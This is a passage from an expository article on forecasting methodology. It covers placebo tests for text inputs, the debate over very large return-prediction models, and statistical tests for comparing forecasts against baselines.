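The most surprising number is the last value's error, which is almost twice the mean's. With the earlier formula for persistence, $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and a training-mean error of at least $\sigma^2$, the two scores imply

$$\rho \le 1 - \frac{28.71}{2 \times 15.66} \approx 0.08.$$

An interest-rate level should have a daily autocorrelation close to one, which is why persistence did so well for Treasury yields.

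The errors are also the wrong size for forecasts of the rate's level. Gueta and colleagues used only data from December 2008 to January 2015, because the rate's distribution was fairly stable then. The Federal Reserve's target range was 0 to 0.25% for almost all of that time, so the training mean's RMSE of about 4 cannot be in percentage points. If the errors are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), persistence's RMSE of 5.4 would mean that a typical daily move covered a fifth of the target range. The sample must also include weekends, because its 2,207 observations far exceed the number of business days in those six years. Published daily series repeat Friday's rate on weekends, and persistence would forecast a repeated level perfectly.

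The scored target was therefore probably something like the daily change in the rate. Percentage changes would fit the numbers well. When the rate is 0.1%, a one-basis-point move is a 10% change, and one such move about every six days would give a variance of about 16. This is an inference, since the results table calls the target the "next value" and the paper treats percentage change as a separate task. A mistake in calculating the persistence baseline could also explain part of the pattern.

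The forecasts of direction point the same way. Always predicting the more common direction was right 88.5% of the time, and repeating the previous direction was right 81.2% of the time. If the more common direction has a share $p$, repeating the previous one should be right with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2p(1-p)\rho.$$

With $p = 0.885$, this also gives an autocorrelation of about 0.08.

If the models were forecasting changes, the mean's strong performance is unsurprising, because at an autocorrelation of 0.08, even the best mix of the mean and the last value would improve on the mean by only 0.7%. In that case, the result resembles those for stock returns and does not support using an interest rate's average to forecast its level.

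Past rates contained some information about direction. A random forest that used their numerical values was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% for always predicting the more common direction. Adding tweets raised the random forest's accuracy to 93.9%, or one or two more correct forecasts out of about 440. Two of the three text-only models scored exactly 88.5%, as they would if they always predicted the more common direction.

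### The VIX and random words

For the VIX, Gueta and colleagues switched to embeddings and a recurrent neural network, which processes a series step by step and learns which past values and inputs to weight most. Using the last value as the forecast gave the lowest error one day ahead, 3.08, but seven days ahead the networks did better and the tweets seemed to help.

| Forecast seven days ahead | MSE | R² against persistence |
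|---|---|---|
| Last value | 16.17 | 0 |
| Network with past VIX | 13.46 | 0.168 |
| Network with past VIX and tweets | 13.15 | 0.187 |
| Network with past VIX and random words | 13.06 | 0.193 |

Tweets reduced the network's error by 2.3%, but random words (the last row) reduced it by 3.0%, so the gain from tweets is no evidence that the network used their content. The table also doesn't show that random words are better than tweets. The two errors differ by only 0.7%, and retraining the network from different random starting weights could easily change its error by that much.

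Gueta and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have acted as a form of regularisation. This is known to happen in linear models. Take $n$ observations of some real predictors, collected in a matrix $X$, and add $q$ columns of random noise, $Z$, each with variance $\lambda/q$. Once there are more columns than observations, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. If the forecaster chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares, the coefficients on the real predictors are

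$$\hat\beta = X'(XX' + ZZ')^{-1}y.$$

As $q$ grows, $ZZ'$ approaches $\lambda I$, and the formula becomes that of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$. The noise columns fit part of the training noise, so the coefficients on the real predictors are smaller. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) proves this equivalence and warns that the effect can mislead researchers who judge a variable's importance by how much it improves a model.

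Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, forecast GDP growth across countries from 60 economic variables with a mean squared error of 20.24. Adding many random variables cut the error to about 1.0. They also forecast the US equity premium with an R² of about 1.2%, while the methods they compared had negative R² values.

Their theory covers linear models in which a few hidden factors drive both the predictors and the target, so it may not explain the result in a recurrent network. But it suggests a check. If random words help by regularising the network, better tuning of the network that uses only past VIX values should produce the same gain. Researchers should make that comparison before they attribute the gain to any text.

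The reported VIX results do not include the training mean, so the near-tie between the mean and the best model applies only to the funds rate. Persistence's errors on the VIX, 3.08 at one day and 16.17 at seven days, allow a rough guess at how a mean would have done. If the VIX followed a first-order autoregression, these errors would imply a day-to-day autocorrelation of about 0.90 and a variance of about 16. Forecasting the test-period mean would then have roughly tied with persistence at seven days, and the best mix of the two would have had an error of about 12, lower than any network's. The training mean could have done much worse if the VIX's average level had shifted since the training period.

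### The direction of the S&P 500

In the last experiment, a language model called T5 used GPT-3.5's analyses to predict whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall the next day. The best version with both text and past directions was right 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best version without text and 57.6% for always predicting a rise.

The test had only about 90 cases. The standard error of the 57.6% is

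$$\sqrt{\frac{0.576 \times 0.424}{90}} \approx 0.052,$$

so the best model's lead over always predicting a rise is about one standard error, or four or five extra correct forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size, the researchers would have needed about 740 cases, or nearly three years of trading days. The lead over the best model without text was only about two cases, and a test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.48.

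The positive control failed. With synthetic sentences that matched the index's next move, the text model was right only 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A model that cannot use text that reveals the answer would probably miss a weaker signal in real tweets, so the S&P 500 result is weak evidence about whether tweets contain useful information.

GPT had similar trouble when the researchers asked it to forecast the VIX directly. It sometimes declined or repeated the range of the values in its prompt. With synthetic sentences, it identified the direction of the change but not its size.

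### What different placebos test

Many studies measure the value of text by removing it from the model's input. In *DualCast* (2026), real news lowered the model's percentage error in eight of nine comparisons and raised its directional accuracy on the S&P 500 by 2 or 3 percentage points. But removing the news also removes every side effect of an extra input, including any regularisation. A placebo, such as meaningless text, keeps some of these side effects, and the choice of placebo determines what the comparison measures.

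| Replacement for the real text | If the real text does better, the gain depends on |
|---|---|
| Random words | Having real language, on the right topic or date |
| Real text from other dates | Matching the text to the date |
| Another company's news from the same day | What the news says about the company |
| The same company's text from another day that year | That day's text, beyond the company's usual topics |
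| The number of documents only | The content of the documents, beyond their arrival |

In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three forecasting models that combine numbers with text, using data from nine fields, including the economy, energy and health. They removed the text or replaced it with a fixed phrase, text from other dates or text from another field. None of this changed the average squared error by more than 0.2%.

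Yet switching off the text component raised the error of two models, by 1.9% and 7.5%. The same switch also turned off a column of numbers in the dataset. A language model had produced these numbers from past values of the target, and they were close to a running average. The model with the 7.5% increase used this column for half of its forecast. For the other model, removing the column but keeping the text raised the error by 1.5%, which is most of the 1.9% increase. The apparent benefit of the text therefore came mainly from mixing the model's forecast with something close to an average of past values.

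These models also failed a positive control. Text that listed the true future values did not improve their forecasts, partly because the language models that encoded the text represent numbers poorly. As with the S&P 500, the result shows that the models did not use the text, but a better model might still get useful information from it. *When Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) tested such models more broadly and found that they do not consistently beat the best models that use numbers alone.

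#### Company identity and the amount of news

In a study of many companies, text can improve a forecast just by identifying the company, even if it contains no information about what will happen next. For example, a model given Reddit posts about a volatile technology firm and a stable utility could get a high R² by learning each firm's average volatility. It would then do little more than predict each firm's training mean.

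*More Mentions, Less Information?* (2026) separates this effect from the information in each day's posts. The researchers randomly shuffle the posts across days within each firm and year, so the text still identifies the firm but no longer matches the day. They then refit the models and repeat the process with 1,000 random seeds. They also measure how much the posts improve on HAR, which already captures most of each firm's usual volatility.

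The amount of text can be informative too, since more documents appear when something is happening. In *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, Ning and Zhu (2026) forecast Australian electricity prices with and without news articles. Adding only the number of articles and the number that the language model failed to process reduced the mean absolute error by 3.0%. Adding the articles' content as well brought the reduction to 3.6%, but the extra gain was not statistically significant. A model that used only past prices was more accurate than all the versions with news.

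Ning and Zhu also used notices from the electricity market's operator to forecast prices 5 to 30 minutes ahead. Two of three ways of representing the notices' content reduced the error further than the counts did, but only by about 0.1% and 0.5%. When they replaced the notices with those available 28 days earlier, the forecasts were worse with one version of the counts but not with another.

The same may be true of stock volatility. Ning and Zhu cite work by Bodilsen and Lunde in which the number of overnight news items about a firm improved volatility forecasts, while the sentiment of the news added little.

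#### News about the wrong company

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested language models that trade shares of 56 large US companies. Two models traded in three separate years, three times each, with real headlines, no headlines or another company's headlines. Their returns were on average 0.3 percentage points lower without headlines than with real ones (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7), and 2.2 points lower with another company's headlines (−5.3 to +1.1).

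These intervals are wide enough to include a useful effect, but other evidence from the study also suggests that the headlines had little value. News was the stated reason for 29% of the models' decisions, and the models tended to buy shares with positive news. But the news score in their prompts had a correlation of 0.004 with returns relative to the market over the next five days. An explanation that cites the news is therefore weak evidence that the news improved the decision.

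A placebo test with meaningless text cannot detect whether the real text reached the model too early. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% when the test used the actual publication times and traded at the next market opening. Many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the first test let the rule trade on news before it was published. Shuffling those headlines would have removed the profit and made the real ones look informative, so researchers have to check publication times separately.

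#### When the text does help

Yi, Yuan and Lestas (2026), in *TRACE*, found that text clearly improved forecasts of US electricity prices. They used official notices about cold weather, shortages and other grid problems, including only those available before the forecast deadline. On 6 January 2022, for example, the grid operator issued a cold-weather alert before the market set the next day's prices. In northern Illinois, nine of those hourly prices were higher than any in the previous 14 days.

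In the main test, the researchers had a language model rate what the notices implied for prices, and a small network used the ratings to adjust the forecasts of seven pretrained models in five regions. They compared this network with the same network without the ratings. They scored forecasts of the price that should be exceeded only 10% of the time, using a loss that penalises a forecast nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high. The ratings reduced this loss in all 70 comparisons, by a median of 7.4%.

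The notices also had to match the day to improve forecasts. Forecasts using the correct notices were better than the average of 1,000 random re-pairings in all 70 comparisons, by a median of 13.9%. Text from the wrong day made forecasts worse than no text at all, so comparing the real notices only with this placebo would have nearly doubled the apparent gain. A placebo can make forecasts worse when a model has learned to rely on its text, so researchers need to report the score without text as well as the score with the placebo.

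Ning and Zhu point out that the study has no baseline that uses only the number of notices, so part of the gain could come simply from a notice appearing. But the content evidently mattered too, because even among days with notices, the language model's ratings of the risk of high prices correlated in every region with what happened.

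## Tests on artificial data and the dispute over very large models

Placebo inputs also feature in a dispute over stock returns. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue that models with far more parameters than training observations predict the US market better than small ones, and that forecasters should use the largest model they can compute. The paper's most extreme model fits 12,000 coefficients to 12 monthly returns. Critics reply that this model does little more than average those 12 returns.

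### How 15 predictors become 12,000 features

The inputs are 14 of Welch and Goyal's predictors and the previous month's market return. To make a pair of random Fourier features, the researchers draw 15 random weights $\omega$ from a normal distribution, form the weighted sum of the predictors $x_t$, and take its sine and cosine:

$$\sin(2\,\omega'x_t), \qquad \cos(2\,\omega'x_t).$$

Repeating this 6,000 times gives 12,000 features. They contain no new information, but a linear regression on enough of them can approximate almost any smooth relationship between the predictors and returns. Kelly and colleagues divide each return by the volatility of the previous 12 months, fit the regression to the latest 12, 60 or 120 months, and forecast the next month's return.

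When there are more features than months, ridgeless regression picks the perfectly fitting coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, which ridge regression also gives as its penalty approaches zero. A perfect fit to noisy returns sounds disastrous, but the damage depends on the number of features. Suppose that $P$ independent features have no connection with returns, and that the regression uses $T$ months. Estimation then adds approximately

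$$\frac{P}{T-P}\,\sigma^2 \;\text{ if } P<T, \qquad \frac{T}{P-T}\,\sigma^2 \;\text{ if } P>T$$

to the noise variance $\sigma^2$. With 12 months of data, this gives:

| Number of features | 6 | 11 | 13 | 24 | 120 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error, % of noise variance | 100 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 100 | 11 | 0.1 |

The error rises sharply to a peak where the number of features equals the number of months, then falls as more features are added. When the features carry some signal, the error can also fall before the peak, and statisticians call this pattern of two falls double descent. Beyond the peak, the regression spreads its fit over so many features that each coefficient is tiny, and its forecasts for new months shrink towards zero.

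Kelly and colleagues add that more features approximate the true relationship better. They prove that with the right amount of shrinkage, expected forecast accuracy and trading performance rise with the number of features. But the error in the table falls even though the features are useless, so a falling error is not in itself evidence that a model has learned anything.

Without explicit shrinkage, ridgeless regression captures only a share $T/P$ of the signal if the features have equally important effects. With a total signal variance of $S$, its error above the noise is $S(1-T/P) + \sigma^2 T/(P-T)$, compared with $S$ for a forecast of zero. It therefore beats zero only if $S/\sigma^2 > P/(P-T)$, which requires the predictable part of returns to vary more than the unpredictable part.

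### Making money with a negative R²

The trading strategy holds the market in proportion to the forecast. In the table, "linear" means a regression on the original 15 predictors, and the penalty is 1,000 unless the table lists another value. The Sharpe ratios are annual. The information ratio is the strategy's average return beyond what a constant holding of the market explains, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return.

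| Training window | Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Linear, no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 12 months | Linear | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 12,000 features | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months | Linear | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months | 12,000 features | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 months | Linear | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | 12,000 features | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

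The second row combines a negative R² with a good Sharpe ratio. By the earlier formula, R² is negative when forecasts vary too much, even if they correlate with returns, but the scale of the forecasts doesn't affect the Sharpe ratio. For example, if returns have a mean of zero, forecasts that have a correlation of 0.1 with them and a standard deviation 0.3 times that of returns have an R² of −3%. Dividing every forecast by three raises the R² to +1%. The annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.35 in both cases, because the change also divides the strategy's average return and risk by three.

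A high Sharpe ratio doesn't show that a model beats a constant forecast, however. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an investor who always held the same amount of the market, which requires no model, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 in these data. The large model's was 0.47. Its information ratio of 0.31 is better evidence for the model, because it implies that the best mix of the strategy and the market, chosen in hindsight, would have had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.60.

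The R² of 0.6% is harder to interpret because it depends on the baseline. The theory sets the market's average return to zero, which makes zero the natural baseline. But the scaled returns averaged 0.16 with a variance of about 1.19, so a constant forecast of 0.16 would have an R² of about 2% against zero. If Kelly and colleagues used zero as the baseline, their 12,000-feature model was less accurate than a well-estimated mean.

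Scaling the returns can also create predictability. If the expected return is constant, dividing it by recent volatility gives a higher number in calm months than in turbulent ones. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, calculates that this scaling alone could produce a monthly R² of about 0.43%.

### The forecast as a weighted average of 12 returns

Nagel explains the ridgeless model by rewriting its forecast. Let $z_t$ contain today's features and let each row of $Z$ contain the features that preceded one of the 12 training returns, which are in $r$. The forecast is

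$$\hat r_{t+1} = w'r, \qquad w' = z_t'Z'(ZZ')^{-1}.$$

It is a weighted sum of the 12 returns, and each weight depends on how similar the predictors were at that time to today's predictors. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between today and $k$ months ago is close to a Gaussian kernel:

$$\exp(-2\lVert x_t - x_{t-k}\rVert^2).$$

With several decades of data, this would be a sensible method. It would find past months with similar interest rates and valuations and average the returns that followed. But most of the predictors change slowly, so in a 12-month window the most similar months are the most recent ones.

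In a simplified case, the squared distance between two months' predictors grows by $s^2$ for every month between them. The similarity over $k$ months is then $\rho^k$, with $\rho = e^{-2s^2}$, and the formula puts a weight of $\rho$ on the latest return and zero on the other 11. If $s^2$ is 0.8, the forecast is 20% of last month's return. If the predictors become more volatile and $s^2$ doubles, that share falls to 4%.

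The actual model spreads the weights more widely, partly because Kelly and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation within the window. Nagel found that the average weight was highest for the latest return and declined for older ones, and that all the weights tended to be smaller when the predictors had been volatile. A simple rule imitates this:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{\sigma_x^2}\sum_{k=1}^{12}\frac{13-k}{78}\,r_{t+1-k},$$

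where $\sigma_x^2$ is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the window. The sum is a mean of the past year's returns that gives 15% of the weight to the latest month and 1% to the oldest. Traders call a strategy that buys after high returns momentum, and this one also takes smaller positions in volatile times.

The large model in the original paper reduced its market position before 14 of 15 recessions, and Kelly and colleagues concluded that it had learned to do so. There is a simpler explanation in Nagel's rule, which also tends to cut its position before recessions because the predictors become more volatile.

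### Artificial returns and scrambled predictors

Nagel then tested whether the model had learned from the data that momentum was profitable. In the first test, Nagel added artificial noise to the market's returns:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \xi_t - 0.2\,\xi_{t-1} - 0.2\,\xi_{t-2},$$

where each $\xi$ is random with a standard deviation of 10%. A high return now tends to precede lower returns, so a model that learned from these data should stop following momentum.

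The second test kept the real returns and changed the predictors. Nagel fitted a first-order autoregression to each predictor, randomly flipped the signs of its monthly shocks, and rebuilt the series from the flipped shocks. This removes most of the information in the predictors' direction but keeps their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods. The table gives information ratios, with t-statistics in brackets, for unscaled returns and a 12-month window.

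| Data | 12,000 features, ridgeless | Nagel's simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Artificial returns with reversals | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Real returns, scrambled predictors | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) |

On the artificial returns, the large model still followed momentum and lost money. With scrambled predictors, it kept about nine-tenths of its original information ratio. On the real data, adding the simple rule as a second benchmark alongside the market removed about two-thirds of the model's extra return, and the rest was not statistically significant (t = 0.9).

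The loss on artificial returns is only marginally significant, and the reversals in those returns were hard to detect. The added noise has almost four times the variance of actual returns, and the resulting autocorrelations are only slightly below −0.1. With 12 observations, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.29, so no method could have detected the reversals reliably. But real momentum is just as hard to detect in 12 months of data, which supports Nagel's view that the model did not learn momentum from them.

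In every least-squares or ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the forecast is a weighted sum of past returns whose weights depend only on the predictors. Such regressions can still learn when they have enough data, so the formula for the weights doesn't by itself prove that a model has failed to learn. The problem is the short window, which contains too few different market conditions to compare.

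Scrambling the predictors is also an imperfect test, as Nagel acknowledges, because the scrambled series still show when the predictors were volatile. A flexible model could in principle learn a link between that volatility and later returns.

### The missing intercept and the averaging of results

Kelly and colleagues left the intercept out of their regressions, so shrinkage pulls their forecasts towards zero rather than the training mean. According to Guo and colleagues, Daniel Buncic's working paper *Simplified* (2025) finds that the advantage of complexity disappears when the regression includes an intercept and the researcher combines the random draws differently.

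Guo and colleagues investigated the intercept themselves, using 12,000 features, a 12-month window, and returns from 1931 to 2020. The "12-month mean" column gives the correlation between each strategy's returns and those of a strategy whose forecast is the average of the past 12 returns.

| Version, penalty of 1,000 | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic of extra return over the market | Correlation with 12-month mean |
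|---|---|---|---|
| No intercept, original features | 0.46 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| No intercept, features with their means removed | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.00 |
| Intercept included | 0.45 | 2.9 | 0.97 |

The features barely change within 12 months, so a regression without an intercept can use them as substitute constants. Subtracting the features' means prevents this, and most of the performance disappears. Adding an intercept restores the performance, but the strategy is then almost the same as using the 12-month mean.

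With an intercept, the large model's R² against the 12-month mean was about zero, and the ridgeless version's was about −1%. The 12-month mean is a weak baseline. If monthly returns are independent, forecasting with the average of only 12 of them adds 8.3% to the noise variance, whereas forecasting zero adds about 2%. The long-run historical average used in most tests of market returns would be harder to beat, though momentum in the early decades narrows the gap between the two averages.

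The 12-month mean explains the original version, which has no intercept, less well. Some extra return remained after Guo and colleagues controlled for both the market and the 12-month mean, with a t-statistic of 1.8. Their strongest evidence comes from a placebo test of the version with an intercept, in which they replaced each window's features with a block from a randomly chosen period. The Sharpe ratio was 0.43 with the real features and averaged 0.43 across 100 sets of replacements.

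The performance also depends heavily on the early decades. From 1975 to 2020, the large model with an intercept had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for holding the market. Nagel likewise found that almost all of the ridgeless strategy's extra return came before or during the 1970s.

Buncic's second criticism concerns the random weights. Kelly and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights, calculated a Sharpe ratio for each, and averaged the ratios. Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned this average. An investor would average the 1,000 forecasts first and trade on the result. Nagel reports that when Buncic averaged the forecasts first, performance no longer rose with the number of features.

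The order matters most for small models. A model with two random features produces erratic forecasts, and averaging 1,000 of them cancels much of the noise. With 12,000 features, the forecasts hardly differ between draws, so averaging changes little. Buncic's second criticism therefore weakens the claim that large models beat small ones, but it does not explain why the largest model made money.

### Kelly and Malamud's reply

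In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (last revised November 2025), Kelly and Malamud respond that these criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or evidence. They argue that the average of many small models is itself a complex model. This is reasonable, since 1,000 models with two random features each use 2,000 features in total. It also changes the practical advice, because an investor could then get the same benefit by averaging small models.

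Kelly and colleagues defend leaving out the intercept because the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. Guo and colleagues answer that the regressions used scaled returns, whose average is 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. The scaled average is the one that matters for forecast accuracy. Using it as a constant forecast gives an R² of about 2% relative to a forecast of zero, more than the 0.6% that Kelly and colleagues report for their best model.

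Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel devised the momentum rule after seeing their results. That makes the rule's profits less impressive, since an investor in 1930 would have had no particular reason to choose it. But Nagel uses the rule to describe what the large model does, and when he devised it doesn't affect whether that description is accurate.

They ran their own placebo test, using artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but had constant volatility. As Nagel describes it, the large model did not reproduce its success with these predictors. It did reproduce most of that success with scrambled predictors that kept the real changes in volatility. The two tests suggest that the model's profits depend on when the predictors are volatile and hardly at all on whether they rise or fall.

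#### Nominal and effective complexity

A central part of the reply distinguishes nominal from effective complexity. Nominal complexity is the number of coefficients. Effective complexity measures how strongly the fitted values respond to the training data. For ridge regression with an intercept, Guo and colleagues calculate it as

$$1 + \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2 + z},$$

where $z$ is the penalty and $d_j^2$ is the variance of the training features in direction $j$. A direction with much more variance than the penalty counts as nearly one parameter, and one with much less counts as almost none. As the penalty grows, the total falls to 1, which is the training mean.

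When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty anew each month, their model with 12,000 features had a median effective complexity of about 2.5 in the 12-month window. This figure is rough, because each choice depended on the model's forecast for a single validation month. Still, it illustrates Kelly and Malamud's point that the number of coefficients is a poor predictor of overfitting. It also shows that a model with thousands of coefficients can be close to a constant forecast, so if such a model forecasts well, complexity is not necessarily the reason.

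#### Limits to learning

Kelly and Malamud also stress that a model trained on little data forecasts returns less accurately than their true predictability allows. Using the bound described earlier, Chen and colleagues find that this shortfall is large for stock returns, bond yields, credit spreads and valuation ratios. This weakens Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the standard predictors have no true forecasting power, which rests partly on the large model failing to beat the mean.

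Nagel uses the same limits to challenge the original result. In the original theory's numerical example, an investor who knew the true relationship would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.38 a month. An investor who had to estimate 12,000 coefficients from 12 months of data would get only 0.017 a year. Even if returns contained no noise, the second investor's ratio would be about 0.10. Kelly and colleagues report an information ratio of about 0.3, which Nagel considers far too high to come from learning.

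Nagel's calculation assumes that the 12,000 features are independent and equally important. The real features all derive from 15 predictors, so they vary in far fewer independent ways, and a model could learn more about them from a small sample than the calculation implies. It is unclear how much more, because slow-moving predictors also provide little information within a year.

### When relationships change

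The large model's information ratio fell from 0.31 with 12 months of training data to 0.24 with 120, although more data should help a model learn if the relationship stays the same. The drop fits Nagel's explanation, but it could also mean that older data were misleading. Kelly and Malamud acknowledge that financial relationships probably change over time and that their large-sample theory does not account for this.

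*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, revised in August 2026, proposes choosing the model and the length of its training window together. The procedure compares candidates in pairs on recent data, choosing how far back to look each time, and eliminates the losers. On 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, it achieved an R² of 4.9% measured against a forecast of zero, 14% higher in relative terms than the R² of the best fixed window.

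The procedure's advantage was larger in the 1990 recession than in the 2008 crisis. In 1990, its R² was 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long windows. In 2008, its R² was 4.1%, slightly above the best long window's 3.9%. The results support adapting a model's size to market conditions rather than always using the largest model.

Laguerre reaches a similar theoretical conclusion for ridge regression on random features. If the signal is weaker in the test period than in training, it distorts the model's relative error, and the distortion grows with the number of features. A forecaster can guard against this with a larger penalty, which makes the forecasts flatter.

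The case for large models may be stronger for individual stocks, where each month provides thousands of returns instead of one. Nagel points to work by Antoine Didisheim, Shikun Ke, Kelly and Malamud, who built portfolios from random features of company characteristics. Their portfolios had substantially higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of training data than with 12, as one would expect if the model was learning real patterns.

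## Audits, significance tests and forecasts registered in advance

The dispute over very large models was partly about two testing choices, which baseline to use and whether to average forecasts or results. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, examine similar choices in studies that forecast stock indices with neural networks.

### An audit of S&P 500 forecasts

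Sitaula and Opitz compared five linear regressions with 12 designs of simple recurrent network and 12 of LSTM at forecasting the next day's closing level of the S&P 500. The data ran from January 2006 to July 2025, and they tested the models on the last 966 days, from September 2021 on. The inputs were the latest close, the VIX, a dollar index, the federal funds rate, unemployment, consumer sentiment and three indicators that traders compute from past prices. They trained each network design 30 times from different random starting weights, for a total of 720 networks.

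The errors for the networks are averages over the 30 runs.

| Forecast | RMSE in index points | R² against persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | 0 |
| Best recurrent network (three layers) | 53.97 | −0.03 |
| Best LSTM (one layer) | 54.06 | −0.03 |
| Best linear model (lasso) | 54.63 | −0.06 |
| Ordinary least squares | 54.83 | −0.06 |
| Worst network | 58.79 | −0.22 |

None of the 24 designs beat persistence on average, and neither did any linear model. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was about 0.997 for nearly every model tested, including persistence, so it was useless for comparing them. The study does not include a forecast of the training mean, which would have missed by thousands of points because the index had risen far above its earlier average.

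Estimation error from noise explains little of the linear models' shortfall against persistence. By the $k/n$ rule, estimating nine coefficients from about 3,840 training days should add roughly 0.2% to the squared error, but least squares did 6.4% worse than persistence. A more likely cause is the rise in the index. When the index is 2,500 points above its training average, an error of 0.005 in the coefficient on the last price shifts the forecast by 12.5 points, which would account for most of the gap. A regression that forecasts the daily change instead of the level would largely avoid this problem.

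### Smoothed targets, missing baselines and the best of many runs

Sitaula and Opitz identify three practices that make published results look better than this. One is smoothing prices before testing, often with wavelet denoising, which removes small, rapid fluctuations. They consider it legitimate to smooth only the training target, because the test still uses real prices. If the researcher also smooths the test target, the reported error is measured against prices at which nobody could have traded.

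A moving average shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the index is a random walk whose daily steps $\epsilon$ have a root-mean-square size of 53.16 points, and that the researcher replaces each close with the average of that close and its two neighbours. Tomorrow's target is then the average of the closes today, tomorrow and the day after. A forecast that repeats today's actual close has an error of

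$$\frac{2\epsilon_{t+1} + \epsilon_{t+2}}{3}, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \frac{\sqrt5}{3}\times 53.16 \approx 39.6.$$

If the researcher smooths the inputs as well, today's smoothed value already contains tomorrow's close. Repeating that value gives an RMSE of $53.16/\sqrt3 \approx 30.7$, although neither forecast has any skill.

A persistence baseline computed from the smoothed series would not reveal the problem. Consecutive changes in that series share two of their three steps, so their autocorrelation is 2/3. A model that uses this correlation would have an RMSE of about 22.9 and an R² of 0.44 against smoothed persistence, even though the real index is unpredictable.

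The second practice is to leave out the persistence forecast, shown in the first row of the table. Without it, the LSTM's 54.06 looks like an improvement on the lasso's 54.63.

The third is training a network many times and reporting only the best run. The best of 180 runs of single-layer recurrent networks had an RMSE of 52.99, slightly below that of persistence, although the six designs averaged between 56.2 and 58.8. Even the best LSTM design could look successful this way. Its RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.56 across runs. If the values were normally distributed, the lowest of 30 would typically be about two standard deviations below the mean, or about 52.9.

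Sitaula and Opitz write that the three practices together can lower an RMSE from about 55 to about 34. They did not measure this, since none of their reported results uses a smoothed target. Leaving out a baseline cannot change a model's RMSE, and they estimate that picking the best run lowers it by 1 to 3 points, so smoothing would have to account for nearly all of the drop. The moving-average example suggests that a drop this large is possible, but its size would depend on the smoothing method.

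### The Diebold–Mariano test

Instead of picking one run, a researcher can average the forecasts of several. Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten networks of the best LSTM design and ten of the best recurrent design, then compared each average with persistence in a Diebold–Mariano test. Let $d_t$ be the network's squared error on day $t$ minus persistence's, and let $\bar d$ be its average over $T$ test days. The statistic is

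$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}},$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of $d_t$. For forecasts $h$ periods ahead, consecutive errors overlap, so $\hat V$ also includes twice the autocovariances of $d_t$ up to lag $h-1$. If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, the statistic is approximately standard normal, and it falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

The intervals in the last column follow from the reported statistics.

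| Average of ten networks | RMSE | DM | p-value | 95% interval for R² against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.90 | 1.35 | 0.18 | −6.9% to +1.3% |
| Recurrent network | 53.71 | 1.15 | 0.25 | −5.6% to +1.5% |

Neither p-value is below 0.05, so the test does not show that the networks are worse than persistence. It also does not show that they are equally good, because the LSTM's true squared error could be 7% higher than persistence's or 1% lower, and a 1% improvement would be a considerable success for daily stock returns.

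The test has little power because good return forecasts differ so little from the baseline. Suppose that a model forecasts the predictable part of returns perfectly, and that this part explains a share $R^2$ of their variance. The average gain is then $R^2\sigma^2$, but the daily gain has a standard deviation of about $2\sigma^2\sqrt{R^2}$. The expected size of the statistic is therefore

$$|\text{DM}| \approx \tfrac12\sqrt{T R^2}.$$

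With 966 days and an R² of 0.5%, the expected test statistic is only 1.1. It must be about 2.8 for an 80% chance of a significant result, which requires $T \approx 31/R^2$ days. For an R² of 0.5%, that is about 6,300 days, or 25 years. A test of 966 days can reliably detect only an R² of 3% or more.

### The Clark–West adjustment

The Diebold–Mariano test has a further problem when the model nests the baseline, meaning that it contains the baseline as a special case. A regression with an intercept nests the training mean because it reduces to that mean when all its slopes are zero. If the true slopes are zero, the noise from estimating them makes the regression's expected error larger than the mean's. A test whose null hypothesis is equal expected errors therefore rarely shows the regression to be better, even when the predictors contain some information.

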